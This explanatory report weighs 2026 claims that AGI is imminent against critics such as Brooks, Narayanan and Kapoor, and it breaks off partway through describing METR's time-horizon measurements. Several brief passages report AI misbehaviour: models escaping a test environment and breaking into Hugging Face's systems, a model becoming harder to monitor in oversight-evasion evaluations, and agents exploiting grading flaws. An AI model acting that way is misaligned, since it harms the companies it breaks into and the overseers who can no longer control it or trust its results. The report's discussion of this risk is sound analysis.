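# Whether claims of imminent artificial general intelligence are justified when its properties are uncertain

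## What is claimed about AGI, and what "imminent" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Ordinary software is narrower; a chess engine, for example, can only play chess. An AGI could apply what it had learned elsewhere to an unfamiliar problem and do about as well as a capable person. There is no agreed threshold for AGI, and definitions differ enough that two people using the term may mean systems that would be built years apart.

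The term "artificial general intelligence" began in a small area of computer science. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, describes the researchers who rallied to it during the "AI winter" of the 1990s, one of the field's periodic slumps. One of them, Ben Goertzel, recalls that anyone who talked of building thinking machines at the time was considered a nutcase. Companies have since adopted the term, and it now guides trillions of dollars of investment.

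In 2026 several people who build AI systems, or sell the hardware for them, said that AGI is close or already here. Some AI developers and researchers also say it could end human civilisation. The dispute is over whether anyone can justify either claim when the properties of such a machine (its abilities, limits, aims, speed of improvement and response to control) are so uncertain.

### Who said what in 2026

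On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch briefing, "For me personally, I do think we're there". *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* (Asianet Newsable) takes this quotation from The Verge. Brockman ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

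Brockman did not say which definition he was using. At the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the exchange from The New Stack and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. That is a little harsh, because Brockman came closer to a criterion in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. There he cared about whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to what the user needs, by whatever mechanism. But he also said that "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model", and that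 somewhere in there OpenAI would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This is a prediction about what people will agree to call AGI, and it commits him to very little about what the machine can do. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI's launch materials make no formal claim of AGI.

Jensen Huang said more bluntly in September that AGI had arrived. He runs Nvidia, which makes the processors on which OpenAI trained Astra. OpenAI used more than 100,000 of them, and 400,000 more are on the way, according to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Huang had already made a similar announcement in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's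 selling GPUs* notes that in March he cited the popularity of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. If AGI had already arrived by then, it is unclear what new development he was announcing in September. The AGI Society, a body of researchers in the field, examined both men's statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found that neither included a specific definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Huang's commercial interest does not make him wrong, but his statement cannot be checked without a definition.

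Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has defined AGI and predicted when it will arrive, and his predicted dates have moved earlier. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he put it five to ten years away in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and in 2028 or 2029 in his latest interview, with The Wall Street Journal Magazine. Part of his confidence comes from the progress of agents. He has also acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. It is unclear whether that includes the dates, but his stated aim is a reason not to treat them as pure forecasts.

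At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that an AGI must show all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, "and I mean all". He included inventing a theory on the level of general relativity, creating a new genre of art, and having the physical skill of an athlete, and he judged current systems "nowhere near". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's forecasts, transcribed these remarks in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* and contrasted them with a talk a few months later in which Hassabis said 2030, give or take a year. Marcus agrees with the January remarks and expects no AGI this decade.

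Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, puts the probability of what he calls "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50 per cent. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with that figure and called it premature to declare AGI achieved, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. In 2023 the Chinese technology site IT之家 traced the forecast to a post on Legg's blog from the end of 2011, in *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. Legg has therefore kept the same date for about fifteen years, while Hassabis has revised his within one. In 2023 Legg spoke of human-level AI and only later used the word "minimal", and it is hard to tell whether the newer term sets a lower standard.

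### The definitions side by side

OpenAI defines AGI in its Charter, which Business Standard quotes. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes Legg's scale, which runs from minimal AGI through full AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Google DeepMind researchers published a separate grading scheme in 2023.

| Term | What a system has to do | Date on offer |
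|---|---|---|
| AGI, OpenAI's Charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with a high degree of autonomy | None; Brockman did not tie his remark to it |
| Minimal AGI, Legg | Handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform | 50 per cent by 2028 |
| Full AGI, Legg | Cover the whole range of human cognition, including new scientific theories and symphonies | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
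| AGI, Hassabis at Davos | Show every human cognitive capability, and physical intelligence as well | 2028 or 2029, if he still means this |
| Levels of AGI, Google DeepMind | No single bar: breadth and performance get separate grades | None |
| ASI | Do far better than people at nearly every cognitive task | None from these four speakers |

OpenAI defines AGI in terms of the labour market. A system could prove hard theorems and still fall short, because most paid work consists of other things. Legg's minimal AGI is measured against the ordinary person. To meet his test, a system must pass a broad suite of typical human tasks, and then teams of people with access to every detail of the system must search for months without finding a weak point. Neither Brockman nor Huang has proposed a test as strict for Astra.

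The definition of AGI that Hassabis gave at Davos in January resembles what his colleague Legg calls full AGI, but adds physical skills. Legg expects full AGI in the early 2030s at the earliest. If Hassabis still uses his January definition, he now expects a more demanding form of AGI sooner than Legg expects full AGI. If he has relaxed the definition without saying so, that explains some of the change in his dates.

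Generality is how many kinds of task a system can do, and level of ability is how well it does them. Much of the confusion comes from treating the two as one thing. In Musser's example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but completely narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general. The DeepMind scheme classifies systems as narrow or general and separately ranks their performance against skilled adults, from "competent", which means better than half of them, up to better than all of them. ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* reported that Legg used the scheme in 2024 to place the models of that time at the "expert" level, equal to the top tenth of skilled adults, but only on specific tasks.

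Someone who cares only about generality can therefore say that AGI came years ago, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google does. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the day already qualified because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first, and would learn better than people do from far less reading. Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, but faster.

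The opposite mistake is to take "AGI" to mean ASI. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now use the two terms interchangeably. The distinction matters because the most serious warnings mostly concern systems well above human level. If "AGI has arrived" means that a language model can attempt most office work, the claim is not direct evidence about those systems.

### Dates, odds and "imminent"

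In this report, "imminent" means expected within about five years, unless the person quoted gives another span. Hassabis's forecast in December 2025 was at the outer limit of that range, and his forecast now falls well within it.

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will exist, and it is best given as a spread of probabilities over years. Legg's estimate of a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028 leaves a 50 per cent chance that it arrives later or never. He said in 2023 that he would not be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2028. Someone could accept his estimate and still sensibly plan for a 2029 without AGI. Hassabis's forecast of "2028 or 2029" has no probability attached, so a listener cannot tell whether he thinks those dates are nearly certain or only the most likely.

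AGI could exist without being in wide use. According to ITPro Today, Legg said in 2024 that AGI might come soon in the laboratory but that practical deployment was "decades away", because costs had to fall and robotics had to mature. Prices have fallen and agents have spread in the two years since, which may have changed his mind, but there would still be a gap between building AGI and deploying it widely.

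### Four claims that often travel together

People who argue publicly that we must act now on AGI tend to treat four claims as one: that AGI will come soon, that it will have dangerous aims, that it will be able to act on them, and that people can prevent the harm. A person can accept any one of these claims without accepting the others, and assessing each requires different knowledge.

To justify a claim that AGI will come soon, a forecaster needs a fixed threshold for what counts as AGI, an account of what present systems lack by that standard, and some reason to think the missing parts will be developed at a known pace. The forecaster does not need to know what the system's aims will be. According to Hassabis, the missing parts are continuous learning from experience, reliable memory, and reasoning that does not collapse into basic errors. Past progress is good evidence about the date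 if more of the same engineering will supply these parts, but much weaker evidence if one of them requires an idea that nobody has had yet.

Dangerous aims are a matter of misalignment, which means that a system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. A system could be dangerous without hating humanity if its aims took no account of people. Assessing this risk requires knowing how training gives a system its aims, and whether those aims stay the same as it becomes more capable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote at Astra's launch that "AI is grown, more than designed," and Tom's Hardware reports his description of an experimental process that often surprises the people running it. If developers cannot foresee what they will get, nobody can confidently predict a hostile machine or promise a friendly one. Some doubt that the question is well posed. Talking Points Memo's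 *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* calls the idea of alignment, of AI that behaves as people expect and in line with human values, "wildly under-articulated" and possibly incoherent.

Whether an AGI could act on such aims depends on its skills, its access to networks, money and machinery, and how well the people and systems around it could resist. Some of this can already be observed. OpenAI classes Astra as its first model at the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Fried explains that this means it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Legg does not count these systems as AGI, but they can already do harm. Breaking into a company's servers is still very far from ending a civilisation,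 and anyone who makes the larger claim has to explain the steps in between.

Prevention requires knowing which controls work, whether they will keep working as systems become more capable, and whether the people in charge would use them. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI is building its systems so "that they are controllable". According to Fried, the company also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than it would like in evaluations of whether the model could evade oversight, and called the decline in monitorability serious. Declining to build the system is also a kind of prevention, and it requires much less knowledge of how the system would behave, but it does require a good deal of political agreement.

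The argument for existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, relies on all of this except perhaps the date. Such a catastrophe would require AGI to arrive at some point, and it would require a capable system with dangerous aims, the means to pursue them, and a failure to stop it. The parties disagree about whether the argument is any weaker if AGI doesn't arrive until 2060.

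### Three positions

Some developers and researchers say that AGI is close or already here, and some of them add that it could end human civilisation. Critics reply that nobody knows what such a system would be like, so nobody can say when it will arrive or whether it will be dangerous. Others say that this ignorance is itself a reason for concern, no matter when AGI arrives.

The third position is the least familiar, and David Robinson is a fair example of how someone comes to hold something like it. He led the OpenAI team that wrote public documentation of what its models do and what risks they carry, and he resigned in 2026. According to Talking Points Memo, he joined in 2023 sceptical of both triumph and doom. After three years he could no longer be sure that the arguments for catastrophe were wrong, though he was not certain it would happen. He thought this uncertainty was enough to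 justify regulating advanced AI as governments regulate nuclear power and aviation.

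## The case that AGI's properties are unknown and the claims unfounded

Rodney Brooks starts from much the same uncertainty about AGI as David Robinson but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Brooks directed MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba. In a 2017 essay for MIT Technology Review, he called the public mood about AI hysteria and listed seven mistakes behind it. By AGI he meant autonomous agents that operate much like beings in the world. He had always worked in the field because he hoped such agents could exist, but he thought nobody had any real idea how to build one or knew whether it was possible. Because AGI's "properties are completely unknown", he wrote, people arguing about it soon treat it as "powerful without limit".

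### Newton and the iPhone

Brooks asks readers to imagine that a time machine brings Isaac Newton to the chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge, where someone hands him an iPhone. It plays a film of the English countryside and some church music, then shows him his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. Newton had split white light with a prism and invented calculus, but he never managed to separate chemistry from alchemy, and he lived a century before Michael Faraday, who did much to explain electricity. He could not explain even roughly how the phone works.

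Suppose Newton then sees the phone work as a lamp, a camera, a calculator and a way of talking to people on other continents. Brooks wonders what else Newton would expect of it. He knows nothing of charging, so he might assume that the phone works forever, as a prism does. He might also think that, since it makes light without fire, it can turn lead into gold. He has no way to tell which guesses are sensible.

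Brooks thinks people who argue about AGI are in Newton's position. When he doubts their fears, they tell him he does not understand how powerful AGI will be, and he answers that this is not an argument. If a critic describes a better way of confining the machine, the believer can reply that the machine would be clever enough to get out. Brooks calls such a claim faith rather than science because nothing could count against it.

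This is a good rule for debates, and a believer can satisfy it by naming some things that AGI could not do. But it rules out only one way of arguing. Shane Legg's forecast of "minimal AGI" comes with a test that a system could fail, so Brooks's complaint does not apply to it. Newton's ignorance could also have made him too skeptical. Before the demonstration, he would surely have bet, wrongly, against hearing a voice from another continent. Brooks partly admits this when he quotes Arthur C. Clarke's law that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and adds that he should probably be wary of it himself.

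Brooks's argument that we do not know a technology's limits depends on the technology being far enough from what we have and understand today. In 2017 he could take that distance for granted. Greg Brockman of OpenAI now puts the threshold within about one model of Astra. If he is right, the engineers are not like Newton, because they already have AGI's close predecessors and know a fair amount about what those systems can't do. They would then have to accept that AGI will have limits as well. Someone who claims both that AGI is nearly here and that it will be able to do anything is therefore being inconsistent.

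### The Frisbee photograph

Brooks supported his scepticism with an example that readers can now check. If someone tells you that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, you assume that person also knows what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far people throw one, whether you can eat it, and whether a three-month-old can play. The image-labelling software of 2017 could produce the caption but could not answer these questions. Brooks warned that when people hear that a machine has performed a task, they credit it with the competence of a human who performs the same task.

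The example is out of date, because a current chatbot that accepts images will answer all of those questions sensibly, as anyone with a phone can check. Brooks also wrote that AI systems were "incredibly narrow" and that machine learning needed special-purpose code and data for each new subject, but a single language model now drafts letters, writes programs and discusses photographs. He took fifty years of difficulty with common sense as a sign that the field was stuck, but within a few years AI systems could answer questions of this kind.

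His warning about competence has lasted better. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* he restates it as his first law and applies it to large language models. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* gives an example from his own work. While adapting a compiler to a new Apple chip, he asked ChatGPT how to do one step. It gave him detailed instructions with library functions whose names fitted Apple's conventions perfectly, but the functions did not exist. A human programmer who knew the conventions that well would also have known which functions were real, so the usual inference from one skill to the other failed. Brooks adds that specialised coding assistants have made real progress since, though he regards coding as a narrow use.

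In the *Three Laws* he also says that language models "cannot reason at all". That claim is harder to defend, or at least harder to use as an argument. He may be right that they do not reason as people do, but this would not establish what they can do, which is what OpenAI's "critical" cybersecurity rating for Astra is about.

The warning about competence should also apply to failures, which Brooks discusses much less. If success at one task is weak evidence about performance on the next, so is failure. A robot's inability to manage a single step in a cluttered house is little evidence about whether software could do an accountant's job.

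### Brooks's own forecasts

Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. They cover self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. In his eighth review, the January 2026 scorecard, he concludes that they "held up pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall. He answers "No and yes" to the question of whether he saw language models coming. He correctly predicted that a new big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that someone had already published the key idea, but he did not know it would be language models.

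| Prediction of January 2018 | Date he gave | How he judged it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The next big thing in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Right: language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context | Laboratory from 2023, in use in 2025 | Too optimistic; long-term memory still lacking |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van into the house | Laboratory not before 2025, in use not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration yet |
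| A robot that helps old people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | Right, judged early |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | Not before 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

In July 2026 he updated the list in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, ruling on seven more predictions before they fell due and leaving 19 open. He ruled in his own favour on most of them, but admits he was too optimistic in expecting regular sub-orbital tourist flights by 2026.

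Brooks's record is creditable, but it provides little evidence about AGI. He scores his own predictions, and he is generous in counting language models as the big thing "beyond deep learning", since they are deep learning. He himself says they use the same kind of network with many more layers. A prediction of the form "not before 2028" also comes true if nothing happens. Most of the predictions listed concern robots in homes and on streets, while the claims made for Astra mostly concern work at a screen. Still, Brooks has published dates and reviewed them every year, which Jensen Huang has not done.

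The scorecard also shows how Brooks thinks forecasters should treat subjects they don't know. In 2018 he nearly predicted when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because the existing price made no sense to him and he had no expertise in the subject. He doesn't feel this restraint about AI, a field he has worked in for fifty years. He gives his reasons in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026): a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, successful software typically takes another twenty or more to spread, and a technology needs over fifty years of large-scale use to reshape an economy. When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that the reader was wrong and was making the "this time is different" mistake.

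The history helps predict how fast companies will adopt AI. It is less useful for predicting when a laboratory will build a system that passes Legg's test, since the research for that may already be half done. Brooks also places AGI in a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. He can only group it with Unix and domestic electricity if he knows something about its properties.

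### Narayanan and Kapoor on the odds of extinction

Brooks does not estimate the odds of catastrophe, but others do. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor make the most careful case against such estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, July 2024). They ask what a government may do with a statement such as "there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction".

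Narayanan and Kapoor accept the liberal principle that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts people therefore owes them a reason, unlike someone who quotes odds on a horse race. They use the example of restrictions on open models, which anyone may download and modify. These restrictions would burden companies and users, who could fairly ask where the 10 per cent came from. Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three kinds of answer.

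A forecaster can reason inductively, from past cases. An insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and the estimate may shift by a fifth or so depending on which drivers the insurer picks. Similar cases are harder to choose for political events. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, says that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. Those classes all contain past cases, but extinction by AI has no precedent, so people have proposed comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

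A forecaster can also reason deductively, from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate the rate of impacts too large and rare for anyone to have seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find that assumption much shakier than anything in the asteroid model, and it doesn't address loss of control.

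The remaining basis for estimating the risk is personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people trained in forecasting methods) estimated the risk and tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts put it at 12 per cent or more, while the lowest quarter of the superforecasters' estimates were too close to zero to see on a graph of the results. Few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the written reasons and found the sort of speculation that anyone might offer, with no quantitative models of the bad outcomes.

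They also argue mathematically that a track record is a poor way to choose which forecaster to trust about rare events. In their example, two forecasters, F and G, both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, and G does too, except that G never reports less than 1 per cent, even for an event whose real chance is one in a million. This makes G a very poor guide to rare disasters. But their forecasts differ only for events with a true probability below 1 per cent, which make up 1 per cent of all events, and even there their scores are very close. If ε is G's minimum forecast, the average gap in their scores over all events is of order ε² under the logarithmic rule and ε³ under the Brier rule (the squared error of a forecast). Random variation in the scores is far larger, so being 95 per cent sure that F would score better requires on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts under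 the first rule and 1/ε⁶ under the second. When ε is 0.01, these are a hundred million and a trillion forecasts.

These figures are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, and chance differences between those questions outweigh the gap between the forecasters. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation puts the number at about a hundred thousand. That is still far more than any forecaster will ever answer, so a record on elections and wars still can't show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks.

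Narayanan and Kapoor suspect forecasters exaggerate the risk of extinction from AI. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts the probability at zero and turns out wrong, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher estimate.

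These numbers matter mainly because they can influence policy. If a government multiplies even a 1 per cent risk by billions of lives, almost any measure looks justified, including a halt to AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell makes it rational to believe in God. They think that forecasts of benchmark results or economic effects can be useful. They also agreed with a forecast on the website Metaculus that gave a 96 per cent chance of machines reaching "parity" with human intelligence before 2040, but they considered it almost worthless for policy because the question defined parity by exam results.

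### Whether unreliability favours caution or delay

Forecasters reply that nobody can avoid making estimates. A politician who calls a risk "remote" has made one, and listeners will interpret the word very differently. With numbers, two people can at least see where they disagree, and can say in advance how far each would revise their estimate after some event, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack that shut down a national power grid for a day. Forecasters also point to past forecasts. In December 2021, when some commentators thought a Russian invasion of Ukraine was unlikely, the combined forecast on Metaculus was 34 per cent. It reached 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, and the invasion began on 24 February.

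The Ukraine example shows that forecasting can work, but it is the kind of case that Narayanan and Kapoor already allow. There had been earlier invasions to learn from, new evidence kept arriving, and the question had an answer within three months. A forecast of extinction by AI has none of these advantages. The point about vague words is stronger, because it applies to Narayanan and Kapoor themselves. They say that nobody can estimate existential risk, yet they conclude that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase that risk, which is a judgement of probability.

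In the comments on the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, one reader asked how anyone could be confident that restrictions would do harm if the forecasts are worthless. Another borrowed an example that he thought came from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suppose we received very reliable news that aliens would reach Earth in twenty years, but knew nothing else about them. We would have no reference class and no theory, he argued, but it would still be odd to conclude that we shouldn't worry. In Narayanan and Kapoor's own alien example, two people announce an 80 per cent chance of a landing and offer no evidence. The two examples differ on whether we have good reason to expect an arrival, which is also what people dispute about AGI.

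The same reader estimated a 95 per cent chance of AGI, a 65 per cent chance that people would build powerful agents before the safety problem becomes easy, a 20 per cent chance that those agents would have bad aims, a 50 per cent chance that they would be able to take over, and a 15 per cent chance that no friendly AI would stop them. Multiplied together, these come to about 1 per cent. Raising the third figure to 60 per cent and the last to 50 gives about 9 per cent, and nobody could show that the new figures were unreasonable. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the final number, but it also supports the forecasters, because now we know which two steps to argue about.

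Narayanan and Kapoor explain in a footnote that they examine only the reasons why forecasts may be too high, because people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of evidence. This partial defence is reasonable as a rule about state power. But someone who fears AGI can answer that a company building it imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, so the burden should fall on the company. Who carries the burden also doesn't determine how big the risk is.

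### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

Their later work relies less on the argument that nobody can know and more on a positive theory of how technology spreads, which they set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is not like a separate species, or a highly autonomous entity that might become superintelligent. The word doesn't mean minor, since it also covers electricity and the internet. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that it doesn't mean predictable either.

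AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, published a month after the first essay, compares AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had an unmistakable goal, since a bomb either explodes or doesn't, and the bomb changed the world at once. The essay argues that we should expect neither from AGI. No particular level of ability has special importance, it argues, and a system's effects depend on how people deploy it, so we could only decide in retrospect that a given system had been AGI. It also separates capability, what a system can do, from power, what its surroundings let it do, and argues that people who fear a sudden loss of control often confuse the two.

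In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told Yascha Mounk that existential threats were among the "valid things to worry about" and that he was glad people were researching them. He still expected the large effects of AI to take decades, because many bottlenecks lie between a capable system and a changed economy. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote he gave in July at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, he called the framework correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will, among other things, gather evidence on the prospects of recursive self-improvement.

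This exception is large because many of the people who expect AGI soon think recursive self-improvement is how it will become dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor have some evidence against this happening yet. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", from August 2026, which rests on two case studies, but the title's claim is limited to current agents. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, quotes a passage from the 2025 essay in which they say that, because they reject a "fast takeoff" (a very rapid rise in AI ability), they see no need to imagine a world further ahead. This assumes something about one of AGI's properties, its speed of improvement. They may well be right, but their argument depends on it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from a year after the essay, grants that they are probably closer to right than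 wrong about the labour market of 2035 but replies that the labour market was never the main question.

### The argument that AGI names nothing definite

Some critics think that Narayanan and Kapoor concede too much by discussing AGI as a possibility at all. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, say that the term has no precise meaning and "certainly does not refer to any particular imminent technology". Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, are mainly interested in what people use the term for. Mark Zuckerberg has admitted that he has no one-sentence definition. The most precise definition Hanna and Bender found was a financial one in a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, which would count a system as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit.

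Hanna and Bender argue that the vagueness of AGI is useful to people with money and power. If AGI will solve climate change, as the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt has suggested, nobody needs to worry about the emissions from data centres. Hopes of AGI helped motivate Stargate, the AI infrastructure project announced at the White House in January 2025, and a House bill that would have barred American states from regulating AI for ten years. They therefore advise asking anyone who promises or threatens AGI which social or political problem they want to cover up.

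It is a fair question to put to a chief executive, but the answer doesn't tell us whether the machine will work, because people can have selfish reasons for saying true things. Hanna and Bender also describe a chatbot as a program that is proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. That describes how developers train the model, but people use the result for translation, programming and many other tasks, so it is misleading to treat it as a machine with one skill. A vague name is also easy to replace. If you replace "AGI" with "software that can do nine in ten of the jobs people now do on a computer, at no greater cost", the claim could be true or false, and all the worries about it still apply.

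Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* makes the more practical complaint that such an ill-defined goal draws attention away from better ones. It cites a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 77 per cent of the experts preferred to work on systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit rather than pursue AGI directly. The poll result shows what researchers want to do, and someone could share the majority's preference precisely because they thought AGI was possible and dangerous.

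Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, takes this case furthest. His *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in December after an earlier version appeared as a 2024 white paper, calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" in its subtitle. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024), he finds three connected fallacies in the stories of doom. The first is the idea that a machine could have a general intelligence akin to human cognition, which he considers fundamentally flawed. The second is anthropomorphism, or attributing human goals, desires and an instinct for self-preservation to machines. The third concerns how much power superior calculation would bring.

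These objections are separable, and they don't all have the same target. Even if Mueller is right that there is no single faculty of general intelligence for a machine to possess, OpenAI's definition doesn't mention one, and a large enough set of unrelated skills would meet it. Mueller also generalises too quickly in his doubt about calculation.

How much power a system gains from calculation depends on the task and on what the system is connected to. Being good at chess gives a chess engine no influence over anything, but a system that can break into a company's servers gains access to whatever is on them.

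### Impossible, undefined or unpredictable

The critics in this section hold three different theses, each supporting a different conclusion, though they tend to appear on the same side in public.

| Thesis | Who comes closest | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is impossible | Mueller | Dropping the forecasts, and any fear that needs AGI | Harm from capable systems that fall short of AGI |
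| AGI is undefined | Hanna and Bender | Ignoring announcements that come without a definition | Whether a precisely described system is near or dangerous |
| AGI is unpredictable | Brooks in 2017; Narayanan and Kapoor on extinction | Distrusting exact dates and odds, whether high or low | Whether to prepare |

A critic can't comfortably hold all of these positions. Showing that AGI is impossible requires saying what it is, and a proof that it can't exist is a very confident prediction about it. If the term means nothing, the claim that AGI is not near is as empty as the claim that it is. Hanna and Bender's criticism of the term is sound, but it can't also serve as a forecast about machines.

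The thesis that AGI is unpredictable is the easiest to defend, but it supports the fewest conclusions. The economist Tyler Cowen holds a version of it that he calls radical uncertainty, in which nobody can list the possible outcomes or give them well-founded probabilities. Someone who has no idea what present systems lack has no grounds for saying that AGI is 90 per cent likely by 2028, or that it is 1 per cent likely. If she has to plan, she should plan for a wide range of dates.

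To say with confidence that AGI is far off, a skeptic would need to know what is missing, why current methods won't supply it, and how long it takes to find new ones. Gary Marcus's claim that AGI won't arrive this decade requires that knowledge, and so does Brooks's claim that no robot before 2050 will understand people as a six-year-old does. Brooks has fifty years of experience, but in his MIT Technology Review essay he called the success of deep learning an isolated event and said that no law predicts how often such events will happen. If so, the next one could come in thirty years or next spring. Brooks's case would be stronger if he gave up the date and kept his complaint about magical machines.

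## The case that AGI is close, argued from measured trends

People who expect AGI soon can agree with Brooks about magical machines, because their best argument doesn't depend on knowing what AGI will be like. They choose an ability that any AGI would need and measure it in successive models. If it has risen steadily for years and nothing is obviously about to stop it, they extend the trend. In the same way, a parent can use a child's past heights to estimate when he will outgrow his bed without knowing anything about growth hormones. This method also avoids Brooks's charge of faith, because the next measurement can fall below the trend and count against the forecast.

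People who argue from measured trends that AGI is close usually point to AI's ability to complete long tasks without help. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began publishing measurements of this ability in March 2025. It did so because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single action, as its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains. The models of that time almost always succeeded at tasks that take a person less than four minutes, and rarely at tasks that take more than about four hours.

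### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a computer can check. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it scored well by exploiting a flaw in the grading. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this usually takes at least a week or two for each model.

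Longer tasks are harder for the models, so METR fits a curve to each model's results. If t is the time a task takes a person, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

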